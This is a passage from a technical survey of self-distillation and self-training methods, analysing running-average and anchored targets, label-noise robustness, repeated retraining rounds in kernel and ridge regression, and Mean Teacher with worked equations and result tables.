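The square root in the solution contains (k − 1/τ)² + 4γk/τ, which is never negative, so both rates are real and the prediction does not oscillate. Both are positive, because their sum and their product are positive. (The eigenvalues of the system are −r, so they are both negative.) The slower rate controls the later part of training and is approximately

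(1−γ)k/(1 + kτ)

For slowly learned directions, the convergence rate is about (1−γ)k, as if the learning rate had been multiplied by 1−γ. For quickly learned directions, it is about (1−γ)/τ regardless of k, because the speed at which the running average updates limits the prediction. The table gives the number of epochs it takes the error to fall to 37% of its value, for γ = 0.5 and τ = 10.

| Learning speed k | Labels alone | Anchored target, later part of training |
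|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 34 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 210 |

Suppose a direction with k = 0.01 contains mostly wrong labels, and the prediction and the average both start at zero. After 200 epochs, ordinary training has fitted 86% of it and the anchored target 61%. After 1,000 epochs, the anchored target has fitted 99%. The anchored target therefore delays memorisation, but prevents it only if training stops in time or something else, such as a penalty on the weights, moves the resting point. Liu and colleagues found that their Kullback–Leibler penalty likewise postponed the fitting of wrong labels without stopping it.

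Two papers from 2026 derive the rate for quickly learned directions in other ways. In *TRACER*, Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the fine-tuning of CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with captions. Their teacher averages the student's weights, which in a linear model has the same effect as averaging its predictions. They let the student converge fully before each teacher update. In the notation used here, each update multiplies the teacher's error by 1 − (1−γ)(1−α), and teacher and student both converge to the solution that the new task's data alone would give. *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (2026) derives the same factor for a teacher's error rate, assuming that the student's error rate is a weighted average of the teacher's error rate and the error rate from labelled data.

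A frozen teacher leaves the student at (1−γ)y + γu₀ in every direction covered by the data, where u₀ is the teacher's fixed prediction. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues count it as an advantage of a running-average teacher that the student instead reaches the new task's own solution. But they object that an exponential average catches up with the student as training settles and stops pulling it back, just when the model's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data is most fragile. They propose an average that gives extra weight to the earliest and latest states, so that some pull remains at the end of a run of fixed length. Their proof assumes that the student's weights move in a straight line, and they note that the pull can still vanish if training continues indefinitely.

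### An unanchored target stops on the way

An unanchored target corresponds to γ = 1, with m starting at the label. The equations become

u′ = −k(u − m)

m′ = (u − m)/τ

The label no longer appears in them and matters only as the starting value of m. Dividing the first equation by k, multiplying the second by τ and adding them gives zero, so the quantity u/k + τm stays constant throughout training. If u₀ is now the prediction at the end of burn-in, that constant is u₀/k + τy. Training stops when u = m, which gives

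final prediction = (u₀ + kτy)/(1 + kτ)

In each direction, the final prediction is a weighted average of the label, with weight kτ/(1+kτ), and the early prediction, with the remaining weight. At τ = 10, the prediction in a direction with k = 1 ends 91% of the way from its early value to the label. In a direction with k = 0.01, it moves only 9% of the way and then stays there.

The gap between u and m closes at the rate k + 1/τ, so even the slowest directions settle within a few multiples of τ. Training with an anchored target can take hundreds of epochs to finish fitting those directions.

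The outcome resembles early stopping. If training had continued on the labels for s more epochs and then stopped, the label's weight would be 1 − e^(−ks). *Toward Theoretical Insights into Diffusion Trajectory Distillation via Operator Merging* (2025) derives a similar formula for image generators, in which a student approaches its teacher's target exponentially from its starting point, and does so faster in directions where the data vary more. The next table compares an unanchored target at τ = 10 with ten more epochs of ordinary training.

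| Learning speed k | Label's weight, unanchored target | Label's weight, ten more epochs on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 9.1% | 9.5% |

In slow directions the two nearly agree, so switching to an unanchored target is like training on the labels for about τ more epochs. The weight kτ/(1+kτ) is exactly the average of 1 − e^(−ks) over stopping times s drawn from an exponential distribution with mean τ, so the final prediction is an average of early-stopped predictions. The same formula describes training on the labels with a penalty of strength 1/τ on the squared distance from the model's weights at the end of burn-in. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues give the general solution for such a penalty.

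Huang and colleagues proved a convergence result for the same kind of target in linear regression. They update the target after every gradient step, with learning rate η. Along an eigenvector of the data matrix with eigenvalue d, each step multiplies the gap between prediction and target by α(1 − ηd). The gap shrinks to zero if η is below (1+α)/(αd) for the largest d. At α = 0.9 this limit is 2.11/d, slightly higher than the 2/d limit for gradient descent with a fixed target. The proposition does not determine where training stops, since every point with u = m has zero gap. Summing the steps in their equations gives the discrete version of the resting point above.

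A shrinking gap is therefore no evidence that the targets are right. The same caution applies to *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which analyses how fast a language model closes the gap to a teacher when neither has correct answers to learn from. The teacher is a running average of the model's own weights and also sees retrieved examples in its prompt. Each update combines 99.5% of the old teacher with 0.5% of the current model, so the original model still makes up 29% of the teacher when training ends after 250 updates. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 3.2 percentage points across four models, but the paper warns that this kind of supervision inherits the model's systematic errors.

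If training never uses labels, nothing in these equations makes it converge to a useful solution. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) notes that a linear network trained this way could in principle end with all its weights at zero.

### When to let the predictions in

The resting point depends on u₀, and so on the moment of switching. Suppose predictions start at zero and burn-in lasts B epochs. The network has then fitted 1 − e^(−kB) of the label, and after the switch it ends having fitted

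1 − e^(−kB)/(1 + kτ)

If the useful patterns have k = 0.05 and the wrong labels k = 0.01, with τ = 10, then with a burn-in of 20 epochs the network fits 75% of the useful patterns and 26% of the errors. At 60 epochs the figures are 97% and 50%, and at 100 epochs nearly 100% and 67%. Switching early freezes predictions that are still incomplete. After epoch 60, though, the network has little left to learn from the useful patterns and mainly fits more errors.

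Dong and colleagues found that timing mattered in a similar way when the teacher and student were different networks. They trained a large network on CIFAR-100 for between 40 and 200 epochs and used each version to teach a small one. The 80-epoch version was the best teacher, although the large network's own accuracy did not decline with longer training. They argue that a teacher that has fitted its training labels exactly gives the student no information beyond those labels.

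Burn-in remains common in newer methods. *What Do Students Learn?* also starts its running average of confusion rates from a smoothed table instead of the first measurements, because the measured rates are still noisy in the epochs just after the switch.

### A test against self-adaptive training

Self-adaptive training uses an unanchored target. Huang and colleagues varied its memory (τ) and burn-in (B) separately, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised. Under the model, the labels act for about B + τ epochs in total in slow directions, where most label errors lie, so the two settings can be combined into one number, the exposure. The table sorts the nine runs by exposure. At α = 0.99 the exposure is 135 epochs instead of 160, because the run ends at epoch 200, before the target has finished changing.

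| Burn-in (epochs) | Memory α | Exposure to labels (epochs) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 30 | 89.58 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 50 | 91.89 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 63 | 90.17 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 65 | 91.91 |
| 60 | 0.9 | 70 | 92.64 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 80 | 92.54 |
| 80 | 0.9 | 90 | 92.26 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 110 | 88.83 |
| 60 | 0.99 | 135 | 84.38 |

Huang and colleagues' claim that the method is insensitive to these settings is fair for the middle of the range, where five of the nine runs are within 0.8 points of the best, but the worst run is more than 8 points below the best.

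Most of the table fits the model. Accuracy rises with exposure up to about 70 epochs and then falls, and it makes little difference whether extra exposure comes from a longer burn-in or a longer memory. The peak also agrees with Huang and colleagues' remark, in their extended version, that the best burn-in should be close to the epoch when overfitting begins, about 60 in their runs.

The clearest exception is α = 0.6, where accuracy is about two points lower than expected from its neighbours in the table. The run with α = 0.8 is also slightly low. Noise, which the model leaves out, is a likely reason. Random cropping disturbs the predictions that enter the average. With an unanchored target, each disturbance permanently shifts the resting point by k/(1+kτ) times its size, because no label remains to pull the prediction back. For a direction with k = 1, that factor is 0.29 at α = 0.6 and 0.09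 at α = 0.9. Noise from training on small batches causes a similar drift, and shifts from either source fade when the target is anchored.

The poor result at α = 0.99 also has a more direct explanation. Even if the network confidently rejects a wrong label from epoch 60 onwards, that label still makes up most of the target until about epoch 129, and by then the network may have started to fit it. Exposure alone may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. The learning rate in these runs fell gradually to zero, so late epochs changed the network less than early ones. Weighting each epoch by its learning rate keeps the nine runs in the same order but makes the exposures of the last two almost equal, even though their accuracies differ by 4.5 points.

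Huang and colleagues repeated a smaller set of these runs on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise and on CIFAR-10 with 80%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy again rose and then fell as exposure increased, from 70.30% at 50 epochs to 71.38% at 70 and 67.32% at 90. The runs with 80% noise did not follow this pattern. Raising α from 0.9 to 0.95 added 10 epochs of exposure and lowered accuracy from 78.58% to 75.44%, whereas lengthening burn-in from 60 to 80 epochs added 20 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 78.65%. When most labels are wrong, the network may need longer to produce usable predictions, and a higher α then slows the correction of many more targets. Run-to-run variation could also contribute, since Huang and colleagues report no standard deviations for these results.

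The choices Huang and colleagues made elsewhere give some indirect support. The formula for the resting point depends only on kB and kτ, so if every direction became r times slower to learn, multiplying both burn-in and τ by r would leave the resting point unchanged. For networks r times narrower than the standard one, they multiplied burn-in by r and replaced α by α^(1/r), which lengthens τ by about the same factor. When they removed cropping and flipping, the network overfitted sooner, and they shortened burn-in from 60 epochs to 25, a factor of 2.4, and lowered α from 0.9 to 0.7, which shortens τ by a factor of 3.

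### What the linear model misses

The largest discrepancy is in how much the method helps. In the model, an unanchored target produces an average of early-stopped predictions, so it should perform much like early stopping. But at 40% noise, self-adaptive training beat ordinary training with early stopping by about 11 points. Part of the difference may come from the learning rate, because a network stopped halfway through training misses the small, late steps that usually improve accuracy.

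Training in this model also cannot reverse memorisation, because after the switch each direction either moves further towards the label or stays where it is. In a run with 15% of labels randomised, Huang and colleagues saw test error start to rise before the switch at epoch 40 and fall steadily afterwards. That fall could come from further learning of useful patterns or from effects that the model leaves out.

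One such effect comes from cross-entropy. For an isolated example with two classes, a similar quantity stays constant, with the difference between the two logits in place of u. Suppose the network gives a mislabelled dog a 0.90 probability of being a dog at the end of burn-in, and kτ = 1. With squared loss, that probability would settle at 0.45, narrowly favouring the wrong label. With cross-entropy, it settles at about 0.80. The softmax makes a confident prediction slow to change, so the target moves toward the prediction before the label can overturn it.

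The linear model also assumes that the directions, and the speed at which each is learned, are fixed before training starts. A real network changes its internal features during training, so a pattern that is slow to learn at first may become fast later. We cannot use linear theory to determine how much of the 11-point gain comes from these changes.

### A proof that training reaches the true labels

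Dong and colleagues proved a stronger result by changing the target. Their method sharpens the network's current prediction, pushing it towards complete certainty, and then mixes it with the label. Training treats the target as a constant. Without sharpening, the prediction would cancel out of the gradient, as in soft bootstrapping.

The theorem concerns a two-layer network with labels of +1 and −1, trained with squared loss on all examples at once. The inputs form tight clusters, each with a single true class, and fewer than half the labels in every cluster are wrong. If 30% of the labels are wrong in a cluster whose true class is +1, the average label is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the network learns to output roughly this for the whole cluster before it can distinguish individual examples. The theorem's sharpening rule multiplies outputs between −0.1 and 0.1 by ten and replaces all others with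 their sign, so it turns 0.4 into 1 for every example in the cluster, including the mislabelled ones. As the given label's share of the target shrinks to zero, the target becomes the true label, and with high probability the network's outputs on the training set converge to the true labels.

The conditions are demanding. The label's share of the target must fall very slowly and, in this example, still be at least 93% at the end of the first phase of learning, which acts as a burn-in. The sharpening rule uses the noise rate, which is normally unknown. The network must also be extremely wide, with its width growing at least as fast as the cube of the number of examples.

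In experiments, Dong and colleagues set the prediction weight γ to the network's accuracy on the current batch times a constant, raised from 1 to 1.5 for the noisiest CIFAR-10 runs. After 600 epochs with no early stopping, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.82% at 40% noise and 73.91% at 80%. Ordinary training of the same kind of network overfitted at 40% noise. The method keeps no running average, so resisting memorisation does not require one.

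They also measured how much of the target lay in the five directions the network learns fastest. For most of training, this share was larger than it was for the original noisy labels, as expected if the predictions filter out errors that the network is slow to learn.

These runs probably did not follow the schedule in the theorem. If batch accuracy is measured against the given labels, a network that predicts every true class at 40% noise scores only about 60%, so the labels still make up about 40% of the target instead of fading to zero. But a sharpened prediction with 60% of the weight still outweighs a wrong label. The requirement that correct labels form a majority in every cluster is harder to avoid, and many product categories in the marketplace data of Rączkowska and colleagues would probably not meet it.

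## Retraining in rounds: stronger regularisation, and collapse without labels

Self-distillation, in which a finished model teaches a fresh copy of itself, can run for many rounds. Furlanello and colleagues trained student models that beat their teachers, although the later rounds receive no new information about the task. This improvement now has a fairly complete explanation for a simpler model, kernel ridge regression, where each round acts much like a stronger penalty on complicated functions.

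Kernel ridge regression minimises the squared error plus λ times a measure of the function's complexity. It uses a kernel, a formula for how similar two examples are. The similarities split the training set into independent patterns, like the directions in the linear model of a single run. Each pattern has an eigenvalue d, which is large if many similar examples share the pattern. The fit keeps a fraction A = d/(d+λ) of that pattern in the labels. With λ = 1, it keeps 0.9 of a pattern with d = 9 and 0.2 of one with d = 0.25. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel regression, so the results may partly carry over to them.

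### Rounds without labels

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analysed the case γ = 1, where every round after the first trains only on the previous model's predictions. Each fit shrinks the patterns again, so the factors multiply. At λ = 1, five fits leave 0.9⁵ = 0.59 of the strong pattern and 0.2⁵ = 0.0003 of the weak one. The fitted function is a weighted sum of basis functions, one for each pattern. Those with small eigenvalues fade first, so the function depends on fewer and fewer of them. Losing patterns helps while they are mostly noise, but hurts once they contain real structure.

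A larger penalty in a single fit cannot produce such a strong contrast. As λ grows, A approaches d/λ, so the ratio between the two shares never exceeds the ratio of the eigenvalues, which is 36 here. After five label-free fits, the ratio is about 1,800. Mobahi and colleagues draw the same distinction between self-distillation and early stopping, if early stopping means accepting a larger training error.

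In their version, the penalty also changes from round to round. Each round fits the smoothest function whose mean squared error on that round's targets is at most a tolerance ε. As the targets shrink, ε becomes a larger fraction of their mean square, so the penalty rises. Once the mean square falls to ε, the zero function meets the tolerance. It is also the smoothest function, so that round and all later ones return zero. With a fixed λ, the predictions would approach zero without reaching it.

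For labels of +1 and −1, the collapse cannot happen before

(1/√ε − 1)/κ

rounds, where κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. With κ = 36 and ε = 0.0001, this guarantees two full rounds. With ε = 0.01 it guarantees none, so the bound is of little use when the eigenvalues vary widely. A smaller tolerance allows more rounds before collapse and, by the end of the guaranteed rounds, a stronger guarantee that weak patterns have shrunk relative to strong ones. A tolerance of exactly zero would do nothing, since the first model would reproduce its labels and every later model would copy it. In a small example with eleven noisy points from a sine wave, the fit improved at first and then became too smooth, and the solution collapsed after four fits.

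Mobahi and colleagues then retrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, for more than ten rounds. Each round started from random weights and ran for up to 64,000 steps with slight weight decay. They repeated each chain of rounds ten times and plotted the accuracies without tabulating them. Test accuracy rose over the early rounds and then declined, while accuracy on the original training labels fell. The pattern was similar with cross-entropy, which the theory does not cover. Shrinking all outputs equally would not change which class scores highest, so the decline probably reflects the loss of weaker patterns that separate similar classes.

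To compare self-distillation with early stopping, they trained new networks on the original labels until each reached the training loss of one of the distilled networks. The test accuracies of the two groups differed, as the theory predicts. In another experiment, self-distillation still improved accuracy when the new network was trained on only the teacher's top class for each image. This result is harder to explain, because few of those classes differed from the original labels.

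### Rounds that keep the labels

Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance*, put the label back into the target. Each round now trains on (1−γ)y + γ · (previous prediction), with the same λ throughout. Let B be the share of a pattern that the current model has kept. The next target contains γB + (1−γ) of the pattern, and the next fit multiplies this by A:

B ← A(γB + (1−γ))

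At the limit, B no longer changes, so B(1 − γA) = A(1−γ). Substituting A = d/(d+λ) gives

B = d/(d + λ/(1−γ))

This is the share that a single fit would keep with the penalty λ/(1−γ). Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by γA, so convergence is fast. Borup and Andersen found that fewer than ten rounds were usually enough in their small example.

| Training at λ = 1, unless stated | Kept at d = 9 | Kept at d = 0.25 | Ratio |
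|---|---|---|---|
| One fit on the labels | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Two fits, the second label-free | 0.81 | 0.04 | 20 |
| Five fits, the last four label-free | 0.59 | 0.0003 | 1,845 |
| Endless rounds, γ = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 7.4 |
| One fit on the labels, λ = 2 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 7.4 |

The last two rows are identical, so a single fit with a well-chosen λ can do as well as retraining indefinitely at a fixed weight. Any further gain must come from stopping after a few rounds or changing the weight or penalty between rounds.

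Keeping the label prevents the collapse and limits how far the weak patterns fade relative to the strong ones. With γ = 0.5, the ratio between the two shares rises from 4.5 after the first fit to 7.1 and then 7.5, before falling slightly towards 7.4. Borup and Andersen prove that the ratio always grows without labels but need not grow when the target includes them.

They also found a cheap way to choose γ. The fitted function depends linearly on its targets, so training on a blend gives the same blend of two models: one trained on the labels (f₁) and one trained only on the previous predictions (f₂). The weight that minimises squared error on a validation set is therefore the solution of a one-variable least-squares problem:

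γ = ⟨f₂ − f₁, y − f₁⟩ / ‖f₂ − f₁‖²

Here y stands for the validation labels, and f₁ and f₂ for the two models' predictions on the validation examples. In a small sine-wave example, the model hardly changed after one round with this weight.

For deep networks the formula is only approximate. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-50s trained for 75 epochs per round and four random seeds, the estimated weights performed about as well as the best fixed weight found by trying ten values. A sequence of five fits requires 9 training runs with the formula and 41 with the search.

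### When the best weight is negative or above one

Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, asked when one round improves on the teacher if γ can be any real number. A negative γ puts the target on the far side of the label from the prediction. For example, the target is 2y − p at γ = −1. A γ above 1 gives the label a negative weight.

Their main result follows from the shrinkage factor. One round changes the share kept from A to (1−γ)A + γA², a difference of −γ(A − A²). And

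A − A² = λd/(d+λ)² = −λ × (the derivative of A with respect to λ)

So a small γ has nearly the same effect as multiplying λ by 1+γ. A positive γ strengthens a teacher's penalty that is too weak, and a negative γ undoes some of the shrinkage from one that is too strong. At γ = −1 and λ = 1, the share kept rises from 0.9 to 0.99 in one case and from 0.2 to 0.36 in the other.

The student's expected squared error on new data is a quadratic function of γ, and γ = 0 gives the teacher. Dang and colleagues proved that the best γ always has the opposite sign to the slope of the teacher's error as a function of λ. With this γ, the student has strictly lower error than the teacher wherever the slope is not zero and the two models make different predictions. The result requires no assumption about how the data arose and holds even if the test data come from a different distribution.

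The guarantee has limited value, because changing λ would also improve a teacher whose λ is wrong. At the best λ the slope is zero, and a round with that penalty gains nothing. Self-distillation can still beat the best ridge regression with some other combination of λ and γ. Dang and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this, based on how sharply the teacher's error curves around its minimum. In their experiments, the condition held for data on blog comments and air quality, and self-distillation beat the best ridge regression on both. The condition failed for crime data and for image features from CIFAR-10, and self-distillation gave no overall gain on either.

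The method is more useful when λ is poorly tuned. In one idealised case, with uncorrelated features, five examples per feature and a signal twice as strong as the noise, a teacher with almost no penalty produces a student whose error is within 0.01% of the best achievable. Dang and colleagues choose γ without a validation set by using generalised cross-validation, which estimates test error from the training residuals and needs only the teacher and one label-free student. They proved that the chosen γ converges to the best γ as the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion.

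### One round for each strong direction

Ridge regression has only one number to adjust, so it usually cannot shrink every pattern by the ideal amount. Further rounds add new weights and penalties to adjust. In *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators*, Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur (2026) worked out how many rounds it takes to reach the best possible spectral shrinkage estimator. These estimators rescale each pattern by a function of its eigenvalue, and they include ridge regression, gradient descent stopped after any number of steps, and regression on the leading principal components.

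The theorem assumes that labels are a linear function of the features plus noise, and that the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. The features have equal variance in all but s directions, called spikes, where the variance is larger and differs from spike to spike. The signal must lie partly along each spike and partly outside all of them. Under these and some technical conditions, s rounds of retraining after the first fit can achieve the lowest error of any spectral shrinkage estimator, and fewer rounds cannot. Without spikes, plain ridge regression is already optimal.

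Reaching the optimum requires settings that no deep-learning recipe uses. The penalty must differ in every round, and exactly s of the s+1 penalties must be negative and so enlarge some patterns instead of shrinking them. Lecoiu and colleagues also point out that the final model equals a weighted sum of s+1 ridge regressions, each fitted directly to the labels. Retraining is therefore not the only way to build the best estimator.

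Under the spike model, no finite number of rounds reaches the optimum if all of them share one penalty, although more rounds can come arbitrarily close. The share kept after several rounds is a sum of powers of A,

a₁A + a₂A² + a₃A³ + …

with coefficients that depend on the weights and add up to one. Longer sums of this kind can approximate a wider range of shrinkage rules. Lecoiu and colleagues proved that, with any positive λ and freely chosen weights, the error approaches that of the best continuous rule as rounds increase, for general feature covariances as well as spikes. This does not contradict the result of Borup and Andersen, since their limit applies when γ stays the same in every round.

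### New inputs in every round

The results so far reuse the same training inputs. With no penalty and enough flexibility to fit its targets exactly, a model retrained on the same inputs would reproduce its earlier predictions, but this changes when the inputs are new. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) studies linear regression with more features than examples. In each round, the previous model labels new unlabelled inputs, and the new model is the smallest one that fits those labels exactly. The new model keeps only the part of the previous one that lies in directions covered by the new inputs.

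Their simplest theorem assumes Gaussian inputs with one high-variance direction, which contains the whole signal. Each round removes a little of the signal and much more of the noise that the first model learned. As an example, suppose that there are twice as many features as examples, that the variance is v = 49 along the informative direction and 1 elsewhere, and that the labels have noise of variance 4. If the true coefficient along the informative direction is 1, the error from forgetting the signal after j retrainings is

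v(1 − q^(j+1))², where q = v/(v+1) = 0.98

The remaining error starts at about 4.02. Each retraining halves it and adds q^(2j+1)/(v+1) because the new inputs are random. This added term is about 0.02 at first.

| Retrainings | Error from lost signal | Remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 4.04 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
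| 10 | 1.95 | 0.03 | 1.98 |

The total is lowest after four retrainings. If retraining continued forever, the model would lose the whole signal and the error would rise to 49. Wu and colleagues show that this U-shape occurs only when the variance differs between directions. In their calculations, the best round beats a well-tuned ridge regression when the informative direction is strong enough. The comparison is not entirely even, because the retrained model uses many more inputs, which reveal where the variance is high.

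In their paper on unconstrained weights, Dang and colleagues compared reusing the old inputs with drawing fresh ones for a single round, with uncorrelated features and as many new inputs as old ones. With the best weight in each case, reusing the old inputs gave an error at least as low at every λ.

In *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) assume that the original data are no longer available, leaving only the outputs of a trained model, the teacher, and some new unlabelled inputs. They train a student on the teacher's predictions for these inputs, then predict with (1−γ) times the teacher's prediction plus γ times the student's. For ridge regression in the limit of many examples and features, the best γ makes this combination strictly better than the teacher for almost every choice of the two penalties. The proof requires that the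 old and new inputs vary along the same set of directions, though the variances may differ. The new inputs can even be pure Gaussian noise.

However, unlabelled data are not enough to determine the right γ. It should be 0 if the true labels equal the teacher's predictions plus noise, and 1 if they equal the student's predictions plus noise. The inputs and the teacher's outputs are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only these can tell which is true. Dang and colleagues therefore estimate γ from a small labelled set, which needs no further training. Adding new unlabelled inputs can also increase the error when both penalties are fixed at the same value.

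### Classification with wrong labels

Shrinking weak patterns can also correct wrong labels. Dang and colleagues credit *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) and Jeong and Chung (2025) with theory for linear classifiers trained on a frozen network's features. In this setting, a student trained only on the teacher's soft targets can tolerate more label noise than the teacher and classify more accurately. Das and Sanghavi also found that in ridge regression with heavy label noise, the best γ can exceed 1, so the target subtracts part of the label.

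A small example with squared loss illustrates how a student can tolerate more noise. Take ten photographs of dogs, all equally similar to one another, with the label +1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat". Four of them have the wrong label, so the average label is 0.2. Suppose that the pattern shared by all ten photographs has d = 9, while differences between individual photographs have d = 0.25. A mislabelled photograph lies 1.2 below the average. With λ = 1, its prediction after one fit is

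0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1.2 = −0.06

which still means "cat". After a second, label-free fit it is

0.81 × 0.2 − 0.04 × 1.2 = 0.11

which means "dog". In general, the first fit corrects the mislabelled photographs if fewer than 36% of the labels are wrong, and the second raises that limit to 47%.

A single fit with λ = 2 would also correct these four photographs. But a larger penalty can never raise the ratio between the shares above 36, so one fit cannot correct the labels if more than about 48.6% of them are wrong. Repeated label-free fits can raise this limit towards 50%. Beyond 50%, the average label is closer to "cat", so more rounds do not help.

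The gain in this example is limited to the training photographs. The first fit would already give the right class to a new photograph equally similar to all ten, because the individual deviations cancel out. Accuracy on new images improves only if some of them resemble particular mislabelled photographs more than they resemble the others. The example also depends on the mistakes being scattered, because retraining preserves strong patterns, and systematic mistakes are part of those patterns.

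### Rounds compared with a single run

Retraining in rounds and updating targets during one run have more in common than the procedures suggest. The linear model of a single run had no penalty on the weights, and with an anchored target it eventually fitted the label completely. With weight decay of strength λ, the prediction u and the running average m come to rest where u = m and

(1−γ)(u − y) + (λ/d)u = 0

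The solution is u = y · d/(d + λ/(1−γ)), the same limit that Borup and Andersen found for infinitely many rounds of retraining. In the linear model, one long run with an anchored running average therefore gives the same solution as those infinite rounds, and so does ordinary training with stronger weight decay.

The resemblance is weaker for unanchored targets. Dang and colleagues studied the equivalent scheme in rounds, mixing the old target with the latest prediction each time: t ← (1−γ)t + γp. This is the update from self-adaptive training with memory α = 1−γ, except that a complete training run takes place between updates. With the best γ in every round, the error never increases, because γ = 0 recovers the previous model. Mixing the original label with the latest prediction lacks this guarantee, and a second round can be worse than the first.

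With a fixed γ, however, the unanchored scheme gradually loses the information from the labels. Each round multiplies a pattern's share of the target by 1 − γ(1−A). At α = 0.9 and λ = 1, this factor is 0.99 for the strong pattern and 0.92 for the weak one, so after 50 rounds the target retains 61% of the strong pattern and 1.5% of the weak one. A single run without weight decay stops partway, because the prediction no longer changes once it matches the target. With weight decay, the prediction can settle only at zero, though a run of a few hundred epochs with weak decay may end before this matters. In practice, a teacher that changes too quickly can cause a faster kind of collapse.

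The linear model also leaves out the restart between rounds. A fresh network learns from the targets alone, so the previous network's mistakes affect it only through that network's predictions on the training examples. A continuing run keeps its weights, including any that already encode wrong labels. But a single run can start changing its targets before the network memorises wrong labels, whereas a teacher trained to the end may already have fitted them. This is consistent with Dong and colleagues' finding that an early-stopped teacher worked best.

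## Averaging the weights, and how fast the teacher may move

Keeping a running average for every training example becomes impractical as datasets grow. Huang and colleagues needed a manageable 4.47 gigabytes for ImageNet, but a language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 word fragments outputs 150,000 probabilities at every position in a text. Storing the averages for eight texts of 1,000 fragments each would take as much space as storing them for all of ImageNet.

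Each average also changes only once per epoch, when the model returns to the example, so what the model learns takes longer to affect the targets when the dataset is larger. Tarvainen and Valpola considered refreshing all n targets at a fixed interval of training steps. The number of refreshes per epoch then grows with n, and each refresh requires n predictions, so the computation per epoch grows as n². If the model processes each example only once, there are no past predictions to average.

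### Mean Teacher

In Tarvainen and Valpola's method, Mean Teacher, the teacher's weights, θ_T, are a running average of the student's weights, θ_S. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student and the teacher both process the batch, each with its own random distortions and dropout.
2. The loss adds the student's cross-entropy on the labelled images to the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities on all images.
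3. Gradient descent updates the student, treating the teacher's output as a constant.
4. The teacher's weights move towards the student's: θ_T ← αθ_T + (1−α)θ_S.

Because the teacher computes new targets for every batch, the method stores nothing for individual examples. It needs memory for a second set of weights and time for a second prediction per image. Tarvainen and Valpola set α to 0.99 early in training, when old weights are much worse than new ones, and raised it to 0.999 later. At 0.999, the weights in the average have a mean age of 999 steps. On ImageNet, with batches of 256 images, that would be about a fifth of an epoch. The predictions that temporal ensembling averages have a mean age of 1.5 epochs.

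Averaging weights is the same as averaging predictions only if the model is linear in its weights. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weights (1, 3) and (3, 1) both multiply the input by 3, but their average, (2, 2), multiplies it by 4. For a general network f, let the average θ̄ give each past set of weights θ_i a share a_i. Expanding f around θ̄ makes the first-order terms cancel, which leaves

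Σ_i a_i f(θ_i) − f(θ̄) ≈ ½ Σ_i a_i (θ_i − θ̄)ᵀ H (θ_i − θ̄)

where H contains the second derivatives of f. The difference is small if the weights have moved little over the span of the average, as they usually do within a few hundred steps of one run. Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks would usually produce a useless one.

The two averages also reduce different kinds of noise. Averaging stored predictions reduces the noise from cropping. A weight-averaged teacher processes one crop at a time, so its target keeps that noise, but averaging the weights smooths out the fluctuations that small batches cause in them. This smoothing applies to every layer and also benefits predictions on images the network has never processed.

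The next table compares test error rates in percent. Each pair of researchers also tested the Π-model, in which the current network supplies its own targets.

| Task | Π-model, Laine and Aila | Temporal ensembling | Π-model, Tarvainen and Valpola | Mean Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 500 labels | 6.65 | 5.12 | 6.83 | 4.18 |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | 4.82 | 4.42 | 4.95 | 3.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 12.36 | 12.16 | 13.20 | 12.31 |

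Mean Teacher is clearly better than temporal ensembling on SVHN and slightly worse on CIFAR-10. But Tarvainen and Valpola's Π-model was also worse on CIFAR-10 than the original Π-model, so their implementation had a weaker baseline. On CIFAR-10, Mean Teacher improved on the Π-model from its own implementation by 0.9 points, while temporal ensembling improved on its own by 0.2. With all labels, Mean Teacher and the Π-model differed by at most 0.12 points on either dataset.

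With 500 SVHN labels, adding 500,000 unlabelled images lowered the method's error from 4.18% to 2.46%, about the same as the error from training on all 73,257 labels. In tests with 250 labels, good values of α spanned roughly an order of magnitude, and accuracy fell quickly outside that range.

### Stale targets and runaway loops

The memory α determines how closely the teacher follows the student. At α = 0 the teacher is a live copy of the student, and at α = 1 it is a frozen snapshot. Slow averages, cached older predictions and snapshots refreshed at intervals lie in between. A frozen teacher's targets go out of date because they include nothing the student has learned since the snapshot. A live teacher passes every change in the student, good or bad, back into the targets.

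The linear model used earlier for a single run can describe this trade-off. Let u be the student's prediction and m the teacher's. Suppose there are no labels and the target is m + c, where c is whatever the method adds to the teacher's plain prediction. It might come from rounding the prediction to its most likely class, or from giving the teacher extra information. With time measured in training steps, learning speed k and τ = 1/(1−α),

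u′ = −k(u − m − c)

m′ = (u − m)/τ

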